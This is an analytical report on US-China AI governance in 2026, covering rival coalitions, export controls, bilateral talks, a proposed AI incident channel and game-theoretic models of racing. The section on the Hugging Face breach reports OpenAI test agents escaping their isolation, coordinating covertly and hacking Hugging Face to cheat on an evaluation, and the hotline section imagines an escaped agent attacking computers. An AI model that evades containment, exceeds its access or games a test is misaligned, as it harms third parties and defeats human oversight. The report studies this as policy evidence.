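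President Trump has repeatedly said that the country that leads in AI "wins" and that regulation could let China overtake the United States, according to ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026). At a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen, China, in November 2026, he opposed global rules that he said could constrain the technology (EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026)).

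China wants the United Nations at the centre of AI governance. In the Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, the Chinese government said that every country has an equal right to develop and use AI, and that AI should always remain under human control. It opposed exclusive groups of states and the use of technological monopolies to disrupt supply chains, a reference to American export controls. In September 2026, China's ambassador to the UN, Fu Cong, warned the Security Council against "digital hegemony" and called AI "a shared asset for all humanity", according to The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026). China also wanted technology companies to submit to public oversight.

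Each government's position serves its own interests. The United States leads in AI, so it would lose the most from a common limit. China cannot buy the best chips and would benefit most from a rule against withholding them. Their arguments may still be right. Most governments that wrote to the UN in 2026 also put help with AI capacity first, and American officials have some reason to doubt a forum in which nobody can check what China does.

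The two governments were closer in 2024. That March the United States sponsored the General Assembly's first resolution on AI, about safe and trustworthy systems, and China co-sponsored it. In July China sponsored one on capacity-building, and the United States co-sponsored that. Both resolutions were non-binding and therefore easy to support, but the current American administration has shown no interest in repeating the exchange.

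### Where conduct departs from words

American officials reject global governance of AI, but the United States still belongs to the network of testing institutes and has agreed to exchange warnings with China. It therefore seems to object to institutions with authority over it and to large forums in which others set the agenda. A narrow agreement between two governments has a better chance than Kratsios's speeches suggest.

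China's record is no more consistent. It calls for UN-centred governance, but it founded the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) outside the UN, with headquarters planned for Shanghai. It condemns export controls, but in October 2025 it announced sweeping controls on rare earths, metals used in magnets and electronics. It suspended most of them a month later as part of a trade truce. Chinese officials have also discouraged companies from buying some of the Nvidia chips that Washington was willing to let them buy, because they want domestic chipmakers to grow.

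China's promise of openness rests largely on its open-weight models. Speakers at the expert meeting that Tanner and colleagues summarised thought commercial pressure was moving Chinese developers towards a mixed approach, with staged releases. American policy has shifted the other way, at least in rhetoric. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September 2026 that the United States needed more open models to compete with China's, ABC News reported. Neither change has much to do with safety, although the choice to release a model openly is one of those that most affect the risk of misuse.

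It is harder to say how seriously Chinese officials take the worst risks. The speakers noted that the categories of risk in the international scientific reports (misuse, malfunction and harm to whole systems) now appear in Chinese AI law. They disagreed about whether policymakers would act on catastrophic risk before seeing proof of human-level AI, and about whether recent frontier models had already begun to change policymakers' minds.

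### Pax Silica and WAICO

The United States and China have each gathered a group of states around their own idea of cooperation. The State Department launched Pax Silica in December 2025 to secure supplies of chips, AI infrastructure and minerals. Premier Li Qiang had proposed WAICO in July 2025, and Xi Jinping promoted it at that year's Asia-Pacific summit, which Trump left before the leaders' session. The figures below come from Tanner and colleagues.

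| | Pax Silica | WAICO |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 24 signatories by June 2026; Taiwan endorsed the principles separately | 29 countries signed in July 2026 |
| Who they are | The United States, most of its main chip-making partners, the EU and several Latin American states | Mostly emerging economies; no Western and few African countries |
| Founding text | Non-binding declaration | Agreement to establish an organisation |
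| Money | Three planned grants of $1 million to $50 million each | No clear commitments, in the view of speakers at the July 2026 meeting |
| Main offer | Safer supply chains and access to American technology | Help with building a country's own AI |
| Model safety | Not a stated aim | Secondary |

Ten partners joined Pax Silica at its second summit, in Washington on 25 and 26 June 2026: Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, El Salvador, the European Union, Germany, Greece, Kazakhstan, the Netherlands and Panama. Of these, the Netherlands, where ASML is based, matters most for frontier AI. Japan and South Korea were already members and Taiwan supports the group, so it now covers nearly every country that could block the supply of advanced chips.

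A larger set of 35 countries, including the United States, signed a joint statement at the same summit on an "AI Opportunity Partnership" that favours a pro-growth approach to AI. Five days later the State Department invited bids for the group's first projects, using money Congress set aside for secure technology supply chains under the CHIPS Act of 2022. The main project is a digital platform that would record where chips, equipment and minerals come from and speed them through customs. The first trial will be at Panama's ports, and other members may follow.

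The three grants would total at most $150 million, while one advanced chip factory costs more than $10 billion. Several speakers at the July meeting asked what Pax Silica had to offer without a public plan and said its funding was too small for its ambitions, though they expected more money to follow. Members may care less about grants than about staying on good terms with the United States, which sells the best chips and models.

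WAICO is the more formal of the two because its founding agreement creates an organisation. It is less clear what the organisation will do. Chinese officials describe it as a platform for cooperation on innovation and present China as a partner that helps others close an "intelligence gap", in contrast to an exclusive club. At the conference where countries signed the agreement, China's economic planning agency published examples of AI projects in more than 20 countries and an action plan with eight areas of cooperation, one of which is security governance. The speakers thought China had so far helped other countries more by releasing free models than through diplomatic promises.

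China has put forward more specific ideas on safety elsewhere. In Geneva that July, a Chinese government research institute, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, invited organisations around the world to pool their tests and benchmarks for large AI models. The network of testing institutes already does something similar without China. The two efforts could compare methods, a modest step that would not require either government to join the other's grouping.

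In theory, each group could help with safety. Pax Silica's members control the supply of chips, so they could make sales conditional on safety rules. WAICO could give poorer countries the staff and equipment to test models. But neither group includes both the United States and China, so the two countries could not use either one to agree to limits on themselves. Several speakers worried that the two groups together would make other governments feel they had to pick a side.

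### Chips and models as tools of policy

American export controls are the most forceful AI policy that either country has aimed at the other. In October 2022 the Biden administration began requiring licences to sell China advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. It tightened the rules several times, partly because Nvidia kept designing chips that fell just below the limits. The administration said the controls were meant to keep China's military from gaining advanced AI, but Chinese officials saw them as an attempt to hold back China's whole economy.

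In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration extended the idea to most of the world. Its "diffusion" rule would have capped chip sales to many countries and required licences to export the weights of the most advanced private models. The Trump administration, which wanted other countries to buy American technology, cancelled the rule in May 2025, before companies had to comply.

Trump has also treated chips as something to trade. His administration blocked sales to China of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with the rules, then allowed them within months in return for a share of the revenue. In December 2025 he said Nvidia could sell the more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers, with the government taking 25%. A control that the president relaxes for money is harder to defend as purely a security measure, and it gives Chinese negotiators a reason to bring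 up chips whenever Americans raise safety.

The pressure increased again just before the Shenzhen meeting. Chinese developers that could not import the best chips had been renting them in other countries' data centres. A new American rule requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met. Analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) said the new curbs would test how long the two countries' improved relations could last.

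The chip controls probably do slow Chinese developers, which weakens the argument that American caution would immediately give a rival the lead. Dario Amodei of Anthropic makes roughly this case in a September 2026 essay calling for slower AI development. He wants to keep the controls but also writes that "global pacing will require cooperation with China". The Chinese foreign ministry replied that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global governance, and the state-run *Global Times* called the essay a Cold War playbook, according to ABC News. The controls help maintain the lead that might give the United States room to slow down, but they also make China less willing to cooperate.

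In June 2026, the American government extended its restrictions to models themselves, ordering that foreigners lose access to Anthropic's newest models. Anthropic and OpenAI already restricted access in China, so the order mainly affected customers elsewhere, including in allied countries. Tanner and colleagues report that many members of Pax Silica were seeking reassurance about access to American frontier models because the government had put a hold on one of them, Fable 5. Cameron Kerry, one of those colleagues, called the order an embargo in the title of a separate article and argued that it had damaged the administration's hopes of exporting American AI.

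Cutting off access to a model takes effect faster than cutting off chips. A customer that already owns chips can keep using them after a ban, but most people use a private model through the developer's servers, and the developer can end that access within minutes. A foreign hospital or bank that has built its systems around the model then has to find another. Speakers at the July meeting said that several firms were already turning to Chinese models where American ones were less accessible or affordable, or were mixing the two. Whatever its quality, an open-weight model has an advantage here because no government can take back a downloaded copy.

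The order is also in tension with Trump's executive order of 2 June, which explicitly creates no licence or approval requirement for new models. The government evidently had other means of stopping a release. This matters for international coordination because a state that promises to restrain its AI companies has to be able to do it, and the American government showed within a month that it could.

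### The direct talks, 2024 to 2026

American and Chinese officials have discussed AI under two US presidents. The governments usually publish separate accounts of the talks, so the points that appear in both are the best evidence of what they agreed.

| Meeting | In both governments' accounts | In one government's account |
|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2024 | An exchange of views on AI risks | United States: concern about Chinese misuse of AI. China: objection to American restrictions |
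| Lima, November 2024 | Humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons | |
| Washington, September 2026 | A dialogue on AI, and a channel for AI incidents | United States: agreement to call the technology "super intelligence" |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | No specific commitment on AI | United States: some guardrails, and humans in military decisions that use AI. China: Xi's call for more coordination on safety |

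Joe Biden and Xi agreed to start talks on AI when they met in California in November 2023. Diplomats and technology officials from both countries met in Geneva on 14 May 2024 but issued no joint statement. Each side described its own approach to risk and then raised its main complaint about the other. The governments did not announce a second round before Biden left office.

The most precise commitment came on 16 November 2024, when Biden and Xi met in Lima. Both governments reported that the leaders had affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. China's version added that countries should develop military AI prudently and responsibly. The statement committed neither side to inspections or changes in its forces, and the United States had already adopted the same rule in 2022. It still has some value because it is short and clear, and because a Chinese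 or American general who proposed automating a launch decision would have to contradict the head of state.

### Washington, September 2026

American and Chinese officials took up AI again during economic and trade consultations shortly before Xi's state visit to Washington. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described the exchanges as candid and constructive. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026), a commentary from the Institute for Security and Technology, an American non-profit, reports that American officials announced plans for an incident line before the leaders met.

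At the White House on 24 September, Xi told Trump that the two countries had more reasons to cooperate on AI than to compete, and should use their strengths instead of guarding against each other (Xinhua, *Xi says China, U.S. have more reasons to cooperate than compete*, 2026). He also wanted both countries to prevent misuse of AI and keep it under human control. Trump was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

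Each government published its own list of results, and the leaders did not sign a joint text on AI. The entries on AI are almost word for word the same, so officials almost certainly negotiated the wording together. According to the seventh item in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), the two sides agreed to establish a dialogue about AI's risks and benefits, hold the next exchange in November, and establish "a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents".

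The two governments' accounts differ slightly. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) describes a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and says the next exchange will take place "by" November (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both texts). Trump had coined the term "Super Intelligence" because he disliked "artificial intelligence". The White House said the leaders had agreed to use it (CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026)), but the Chinese list says "AI" throughout. This discrepancy over the name suggests the two governments could also disagree about what counts as an "incident".

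The list also includes a promise that the two militaries will conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention as soon as possible. The memorandum is separate from the AI channel, so officials would need to decide which one to use if an AI system caused trouble in a military network.

In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent said that the two sides would use the dialogue to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, and that the talks should prevent a misunderstanding "between our two systems". EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) pointed out that Chinese officials had not publicly listed those subjects. An exchange on testing would fill the largest gap in the existing institutions, because China does not belong to the network of testing institutes.

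### Shenzhen, November 2026

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, for the third time that year. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should strengthen communication and coordination on AI's safety risks and make sure AI always remains under human control. The account reports an agreement to draw up an action plan for relations in general, but no agreement on AI.

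Trump's account was warmer. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that the leaders had agreed on minimum guardrails for AI and that Trump had mentioned a shared interest in superintelligence without defining it. He did not say what the guardrails were. On the same day he spoke against global regulation of AI, so he may have meant something the two governments could settle between themselves.

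Bessent made the largest claim a day later, when he told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Such an agreement would go well beyond the Lima statement, which covers only nuclear weapons. But the Chinese account of the meeting does not mention it, and neither side has explained how it would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

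Even in writing, the phrase would be ambiguous. Human involvement could mean that a person approves every strike, supervises a hundred drones and steps in when something looks wrong, or sets the rules in advance and lets the machines choose the targets. American policy on autonomous weapons requires "appropriate" human judgment over the use of force but does not always require a person to approve each attack. On 5 June Trump had ordered the Pentagon to update that policy within 90 days, Tanner and colleagues report. Observers would learn more about the Shenzhen understanding by comparing the new American policy with its Chinese equivalent than they have from either leader.

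It is also unclear whether the two governments have held a separate session of the dialogue. Two days before the summit, they had not announced a date for one. Bessent had said that the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue, so they may count the leaders' conversation as the November exchange. A conversation between presidents can settle priorities, but it cannot replace engineers comparing how they test a model. Trump and Xi have another chance to instruct officials in December, when the United States hosts the G20 summit, which Xi intends to attend.

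### What an incident channel needs

Suppose an American company's AI agent escapes from a test and starts breaking into computers in China, and Chinese engineers notice an attack from an American address. The channel could prevent a dangerous mistake if Washington quickly used it to explain that the agent was out of control and how to stop it.

1. Each government needs a named office that someone staffs day and night, with interpreters and with engineers who can read the technical records.
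2. The two sides need a common definition of an AI incident. It should say, for example, whether an escape counts if the agent does no damage.
3. They need a trigger, meaning a level of seriousness at which a government must send a warning, and a deadline for sending it.
4. They need to know what follows an alert, such as which records the sender hands over and whether the other side holds back from retaliating while it checks them.
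5. They need regular tests, so that staff know the procedure and a failed connection comes to light before a crisis.

The United States and the Soviet Union worked out most of this for nuclear weapons. Their 1963 hotline agreement specified the equipment and the cable route, and operators exchanged test messages every hour. In 1971 they agreed to notify each other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that could lead to a nuclear detonation. EconoTimes reported that Christopher LaRoche also drew on these Cold War contacts in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. He argued that the United States and China still lack shared criteria for when to give notice and a common understanding of how to respond, so one side could mistake a technical accident for an attack.

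An AI incident is harder to define than a nuclear detonation. In June 2026 an OpenAI model gained access to non-public parts of an Australian government service for health statistics. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached any patient's records. Australia's prime minister disclosed the intrusion on 23 September, according to the Center on International Cooperation, and The News International reported that his government had learned of it only months after it happened. If the service had been Chinese, an American official might have considered the intrusion too minor for an alert, while a Chinese official who found an American AI system inside a government database might have considered it much more serious.

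The delay points to another problem, because a government can only pass on what it knows, and in these cases the company knows first. The June executive order does not require developers to report accidents. California, which has worked with New York on definitions, requires reports of four kinds of serious incident, but the ordinary deadline is 15 days and the reports go to a state office. For a channel between Washington and Beijing to work, laboratories in both countries would need a much faster way to alert their government's duty officer.

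Even when the equipment works, the other side may not answer. In August 2022 China suspended several military channels in protest at a visit to Taiwan by the speaker of the US House of Representatives. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Chinese leaders have tended to withdraw contact when relations are bad, which is when American officials most want it. The AI channel also grew out of trade talks under a treasury secretary, so a tariff dispute could easily interrupt it.

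Kelly and his co-authors therefore argue for a "habit of talking" before the first crisis. According to EconoTimes, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thinks the two sides might begin with limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical information, though he warned that distrust could slow progress. Regular meetings would also help with the definitions, because the same few specialists could work through past cases, such as the Australian one, and see whether they would have sent an alert.

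As of 17 November, public statements did not identify who would staff the channel, what would count as a reportable incident, or what either government should do after an alert. Bessent described the channel as something the two countries were still establishing. China's account of the Shenzhen meeting does not mention it, and by early December there were no reports of a test message or a real warning. Sending a test message would be the easiest next step, since the governments could do it before agreeing on any definitions.

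## Why agreement is hard, and whether a crisis would change that

Six obstacles hinder a binding agreement. Each leading government has a reason to race, and none can easily check what the others are doing. Companies hold most of the relevant knowledge. Governments disagree about how large the danger is and about who should gain from AI, and the institutions that might settle these disputes are weak. In the Chatham House paper *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) argue that such barriers make enforceable coordination close to impossible, and that rapid progress may have to wait for a crisis.

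### The incentive to race

Wilkinson and colleagues write that the United States and China are competing for artificial general intelligence or "superintelligence", which might give its first owner an advantage no rival could match. They add that the United States has no reason to accept international limits on an industry it can regulate by itself.

A simple calculation shows what the size of the prize does to an agreement. Suppose two states have agreed to limit the training of frontier models. A state that keeps the agreement gets a payoff R. One that cheats and escapes detection gets T. If the other side detects the cheating, the agreement collapses, both states race, and the cheater gets P. Let p be the chance of detection. On average cheating is then worth (1 − p)T + pP, and a state does at least as well by complying when

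p ≥ (T − R) / (T − P).

The payoffs below are invented, and serve only to show how the threshold moves.

| Situation | T | R | P | Chance of detection needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 5 | 3 | 1 | 50% |
| Cheating pays more | 9 | 3 | 1 | 75% |
| Cheating brings a decisive advantage | 99 | 3 | 1 | 98% |
| The agreement is worth more to its members | 5 | 4 | 1 | 25% |
| An open race is more dangerous | 5 | 3 | −5 | 20% |

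A government that expects superintelligence to decide the contest permanently is in the third row, where an inspector who misses one violation in twenty is not good enough. Better inspection is one remedy, but governments could also make membership more valuable, for instance by sharing technology among members, or come to see an open race as more dangerous than they had thought.

The formula assumes that inspectors detect cheating in time. If they discover a forbidden training run only after the model is finished, the cheater keeps much of T, and the threshold rises. The formula also assumes that the other side will act on a violation, but a government that values the agreement may be tempted to overlook a small one.

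Plenty of evidence suggests that governments feel this incentive. Mike Johnson, the speaker of the US House of Representatives, said in September 2026 that Congress should "not smother American innovation" (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). Chatham House reports that France and Germany, worried about competitiveness, lobbied to weaken the EU AI Act's rules for large general-purpose models.

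But the incentive does not prevent all restraint. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that by early December the Trump administration was in effect requiring developers to get approval before releasing advanced models. The White House's SI Force (for "super intelligence") had also given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. The United States took both steps without waiting for China to do the same. But it had a long lead, so these steps are weaker evidence of what it would do if China caught up.

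### How fear of losing control changes the game

In the starting case, which game theorists call a prisoner's dilemma, each government does better by racing, whatever its rival does. Both would prefer mutual restraint to a mutual race, but neither can trust the other not to cheat.

In a stag hunt, by contrast, two hunters can catch a stag only if they work together, while either can catch a hare alone. Each prefers the stag, so neither wants to abandon a partner who cooperates, but each may still go after a hare for fear that the other will do so first. If AI competition is a stag hunt, a government would rather hold back than race, provided that its rival holds back too.

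A government's beliefs about loss of control determine which of the two games it thinks it is playing. Suppose that if one or both countries race, there is some chance of a disaster that lowers everyone's payoff by 15 points. The table shows one government's payoffs if it ignores that danger, and if it puts the chance at 20%.

| Belief and choice | Rival restrains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| No danger: restrain | 3 | 0 |
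| No danger: race | 5 | 1 |
| 20% danger: restrain | 3 | −3 |
| 20% danger: race | 1 | −2.2 |

With no danger, racing scores higher in both columns. At a 20% danger, racing alone is worth only 1 (an 80% chance of gaining 5 and a 20% chance of losing 15), so a government does better to restrain if its rival does. With these numbers, that becomes true once the estimated danger passes 10%.

Even a frightened government may race if it expects its rival to, because holding back alone would leave it behind and still exposed to the same disaster. In this example, the payoff in that case is −2.2 for racing and −3 for holding back. The government should hold back only if it thinks its rival is at least 29% likely to do the same. If fear turns the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, inspectors would have an easier job, because they would mainly have to reassure governments that would rather comply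 instead of deterring ones that want to cheat.

Both governments have to be worried, though. If one puts the danger at 20% and the other at 2%, the less worried government is still in a prisoner's dilemma and will race when it can get away with it. The more worried one can see this and has little choice but to race too.

Judging by his public statements, Trump thinks the danger from AI is low and expects little restraint from China, which would put him in the prisoner's dilemma. In a post on 14 September 2026, he called the idea of AI taking over the world a "HOAX" and said Xi had just announced that China would do nothing to stand in AI's way. Ten days later he and Xi met in Washington, where their governments agreed to a channel for AI incidents, so his posts are an imperfect guide to what his administration will accept.

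### Checking, and what companies know

Wilkinson and colleagues state that China cannot accept verification that gives outsiders access to confidential model weights and training processes. American companies would probably resist a Chinese inspector just as firmly, since their weights are among their most valuable property. Verification would be difficult even without secrecy. In 2024 the American, British and Singaporean institutes had full access to the same open-weight model and still got different scores from the same test.

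Governments could remove much of this obstacle with methods that let an inspector confirm a fact about a training run, such as how much compute it used, without seeing the model's weights. They would also need to agree on tests in advance. Neither step would help much if a country could hide an entire data centre.

Companies also know more about AI than governments do, and governments have little money to catch up. Chatham House cites an industry estimate that the largest cloud companies would spend $527 billion on capital investment in 2026. The British government founded its AI safety institute with £100 million over two years, and the EU set aside €1 billion to implement and enforce its AI Act.

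Regulators are less helpless than this comparison suggests. They do not need budgets as large as the companies', because most of the $527 billion pays for data centres that testers do not have to build. Regulators mostly lack specialists, enough computing power for independent tests, and a legal right to demand training data and the results of safety tests. National legislators could supply all three for the companies in their own country without a treaty, so this is one of the easier obstacles to remove. Industry will resist such laws. Technology companies' spending on lobbying in Brussels rose by more than half in the four years to 2025, to a reported $175 million a year.

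### How large is the danger?

Governments will not give up much for safety if they doubt that the danger is real. In September 2026, leaders disagreed sharply about whether it was. Trump used the word "HOAX" that month, while Guterres named runaway AI as one of three existential threats, along with the climate crisis and deepening inequalities, according to the Center on International Cooperation.

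Chatham House traces the problem to a general loss of trust in the media, governments and scientific institutions, which leaves countries without an accepted way to settle disputes about evidence. Developers make this worse by withholding information about what their systems can do, partly for commercial reasons and partly because publishing a weakness invites attacks.

The gap between American and Chinese experts may be narrower than political speeches suggest. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks*, from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, finds that a Chinese regulator and an American legislator would both recognise the worry about AI systems that their operators cannot reliably control. Regulators are also setting similar thresholds. South Korea's rules use about 10²⁶ calculations as a reference point for high-performance systems, and a Chinese technical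 framework has a special tier for models near that level. On this evidence, the sharper disagreement is between specialists and political leaders, and within Washington.

Shared tests and fully documented accidents could narrow the disagreement about the risk of disaster, but they would not close it, because nobody can measure the frequency of a disaster that has never happened. Estimates of 5% and 20% can both be reasonable given the same evidence, and in the example above they lead to different games.

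### Who gains, and who would run it

Most governments that wrote to the UN in 2026 wanted help with AI capacity more than they wanted safety rules. China objects to any arrangement in which the United States decides who may buy chips. Wilkinson and colleagues think middle powers have lost interest in strict rules because they fear losing access to frontier technology. A government that depends on American models is unlikely to lead a campaign to restrict them.

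An agreement could deal with this by offering members access to models, computing power or training in return for restraint. In the first table, raising the value of membership from 3 to 4 halves the minimum chance of detection that an agreement needs. However, technology shared with more countries is harder to guard, and the United States would have to give up some of its lead.

International institutions are weak. The United States has left the World Health Organization (WHO) and climate agreements, and UN bodies face spending cuts. Tanner and colleagues report that the EU, which has the most ambitious AI law, postponed the law's requirements for high-risk systems by 16 months in the summer of 2026.

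Money would help such bodies do more science and testing but would not give them authority, which they lack mainly because powerful states have not granted it. Their weakness is therefore partly a result of the other obstacles, and the United States and China could create an inspectorate if they wanted one. In an emergency, however, institutional weakness becomes a serious obstacle of its own, because there is no time to create new institutions.

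### The case that a crisis is needed

Wilkinson and colleagues made their argument four months before the Hugging Face breach. It concerns rapid, binding, global rules, and they accept that limited coordination in narrow areas is possible now. A shock can make agreement preferable to inaction, shorten the time for decisions and weaken those who would normally block them. The opportunity passes as attention moves on and those opponents regain their influence. Wilkinson and colleagues do not say that a crisis would be desirable or would necessarily lead to good rules.

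Chatham House used three cases to identify four things that determine whether a shock leads to lasting rules: whether people see it as a shared crisis, whether somebody's authority to act is accepted, whether a procedure for turning decisions into action already exists, and whether the main players have reasons to keep the reforms going.

In the financial crisis of 2007–08, banks in all the major economies were in trouble at once, and officials understood how the trouble spread. Central banks and finance ministries already had emergency powers, and their officials knew one another. They lent to banks, guaranteed their debts and bailed some out. The G20 became the main forum for economic policy, governments turned an existing body into the stronger Financial Stability Board, and the Basel III agreement made banks hold more capital. Regulators also began to score the largest banks by their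 importance to the financial system and to supervise those that score above a threshold more strictly. Governments have never agreed on anything similar for AI models. Poorer countries had little say in the new banking rules, although the crisis had hurt many of them.

The much smaller WannaCry attack of May 2017 infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day, locking users out of their files and demanding payment. It hit over a third of England's public hospital organisations and cost the health service £92 million. A security researcher stopped it that evening by registering a web address. Britain's new National Cyber Security Centre had the expertise to coordinate the response, and the government later centralised its planning for cyber emergencies. Internationally, governments achieved little beyond a clearer understanding that attacks on hospitals are unacceptable,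 because no institution had jurisdiction or a procedure ready.

COVID-19 killed more than 7 million people by official counts, and estimates of excess deaths range from 19.2 to 36.3 million. It was by far the worst of the three shocks, but it led to fewer lasting international institutions than the financial crisis. Governments argued about the virus's origin, hoarded vaccines and treated expert advice as partisan, and the WHO could not make them cooperate. Member states later adopted a Pandemic Agreement, but Chatham House says that key parts, including the commitments on fair access to vaccines, are missing or non-binding.

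The pandemic shows that the scale of a disaster does not determine whether countries cooperate. Chatham House expects cooperation to be most likely after a shock that harms all major powers alike, has an undeniable cause, and occurs in a field with trusted experts and existing institutions. This is a reasonable reading, but Chatham House derived these conditions from the same few cases they are meant to explain, and only the financial crisis met them all.

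### The Hugging Face breach as a partial test

Between May and July 2026, OpenAI was training and testing new models, some of which it never meant to release. In the July tests of their hacking skills, the agents worked under weaker safeguards than OpenAI's public products have. OpenAI had tried to keep them off the internet and isolated from one another, but they got around both restrictions, shared discoveries on an improvised message board, and searched other companies' systems for the test answers. By 12 July they had broken deep into Hugging Face's servers, and they obtained some of its private data. Kahn and Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says its AI models secretly broke out*, reported that the agents did this to cheat on an evaluation. The cheating did not raise their scores.

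OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) shows that even the developer was slow to understand what its agents were doing. In late May, one of its teams noticed agents leaving messages and reaching the internet. The leaders who dealt with a related security incident on 5 July did not know how significant this behaviour was, and testing resumed. Hugging Face announced an intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI connected it to its own agents on 20 July and told the public the next day. If a hotline to Beijing had existed and the victim had been Chinese, American officials would have had nothing to send for more than a week after the break-in began.

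OpenAI called the episode a "warning shot" for the world, and two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, published their own investigation. Together with OpenAI's account, it gave governments unusually good evidence. But the breach caused no known deaths, and OpenAI said its own customers' data was unaffected. Wilkinson and colleagues had in mind events such as frozen financial markets or the misuse of autonomous weapons. The breach is therefore a test of whether a serious warning is enough to bring agreement, and weaker evidence of what a catastrophe would do.

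American officials reacted slowly at first. On 23 July the White House was monitoring the incident, according to *White House monitoring after OpenAI models escaped containment and hacked Hugging Face* (Revell, 2026). Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that, on the same day, Representative Ted Lieu presented a bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies. He had probably prepared the bill before the breach became public, since that was only two days earlier. That would fit Chatham House's view that a crisis speeds up plans that already exist.

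Congress became much more active on AI in September, and the recent hacking by AI agents was one of several causes. That month, several current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI warned publicly that their companies' products could threaten human existence. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal asked for a vote on a federal programme to assess AI systems, writing that the hacking by "rogue AI agent swarms" had removed any doubt about what agents could do. Another group of senators began work on a bipartisan safety bill, but LaCasse reports in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* that their main motive was the resignation of an Anthropic researcher.

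None of this led to a vote. In mid-September the Senate had three proposals, including Bernie Sanders's ban on superintelligence, but no timetable for any of them (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sen. John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*). Trump still opposed regulation, and Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) found no consensus in Congress without him. Johnson signalled that the House would not act before a six-week recess. By 29 September, bipartisan talks in the Senate had stalled (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

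The pressure continued, however. By 4 December, members of Congress had put forward three detailed proposals, which Hashim and colleagues consider the most serious so far. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. The strictest, a draft called the SAFE AI Act, would also place government evaluators inside AI companies and let officials limit how fast a developer increases its models' abilities. It is the only one with formal support from both parties. Most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months.

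Governments abroad mostly talked. The Security Council held its September meeting, 21 countries and the European Commission called for control of frontier models, and Guterres asked for a framework within a year. The most specific result was the American-Chinese incident channel. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Bessent focused on the channel in talks the weekend before the summit, two months after OpenAI's disclosure. The timing suggests that the breach helped, though trade negotiations had given the two sides a reason to meet anyway.

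More than four months after the disclosure, governments had not adopted any treaty or Security Council resolution on frontier AI. They had no common definition of an AI incident, and no country had a general duty to warn another when an agent escaped. Congress had not passed any of the bills.

This pattern resembles the aftermath of WannaCry, a limited cyberattack that changed national policy more than international rules. It is also roughly what one would expect from Chatham House's conditions. Cybersecurity has trusted experts, but the harm was one-sided, since an American company's agents had attacked a company based in New York. The president also disputed the danger. But almost any result would fit, because when a shock leads to nothing, one can always say that it was too small or of the wrong kind. The breach therefore neither confirms the thesis nor counts much against it.

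### Would a worse crisis do better?

A larger disaster could raise fear and destroy trust at the same time. In the stag-hunt example, both governments might put the danger of losing control at 5% before a crisis, in which case each would cheat if it could. If the crisis raises their estimate to 20%, both prefer mutual restraint, but each will hold back only if it thinks its rival is at least 29% likely to do the same. If they have spent the same weeks accusing each other of sabotage, and each now thinks its rival is only 20% likely to hold back, both will race even though they are more afraid of losing control than before.

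COVID-19 went roughly this way, and an AI accident could easily do the same. It would probably start in one company's data centre, so the other side would have someone to blame and might take it for a deliberate attack. An accident can also show how powerful the technology is. A general who reads that a few AI agents broke into a well-known technology company may conclude that AI is hard to control, or that his own side needs such agents first. The second conclusion makes cheating on an agreement more attractive.

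Rivals have also reached agreements without a disaster. In 1959 the United States and the Soviet Union joined ten other countries in the Antarctic Treaty, which bans military bases on the continent and lets each party inspect the others' stations. In 1967 the two agreed not to put nuclear weapons in orbit. Neither side was giving up something it badly wanted, so T in the first table was small. By the same reasoning, bans on uses of AI that neither government wants, such as letting a model decide to launch nuclear weapons, should be possible now. The Lima statement of 2024 was a step in that direction, and it followed no AI disaster. A limit on frontier training would be much harder.

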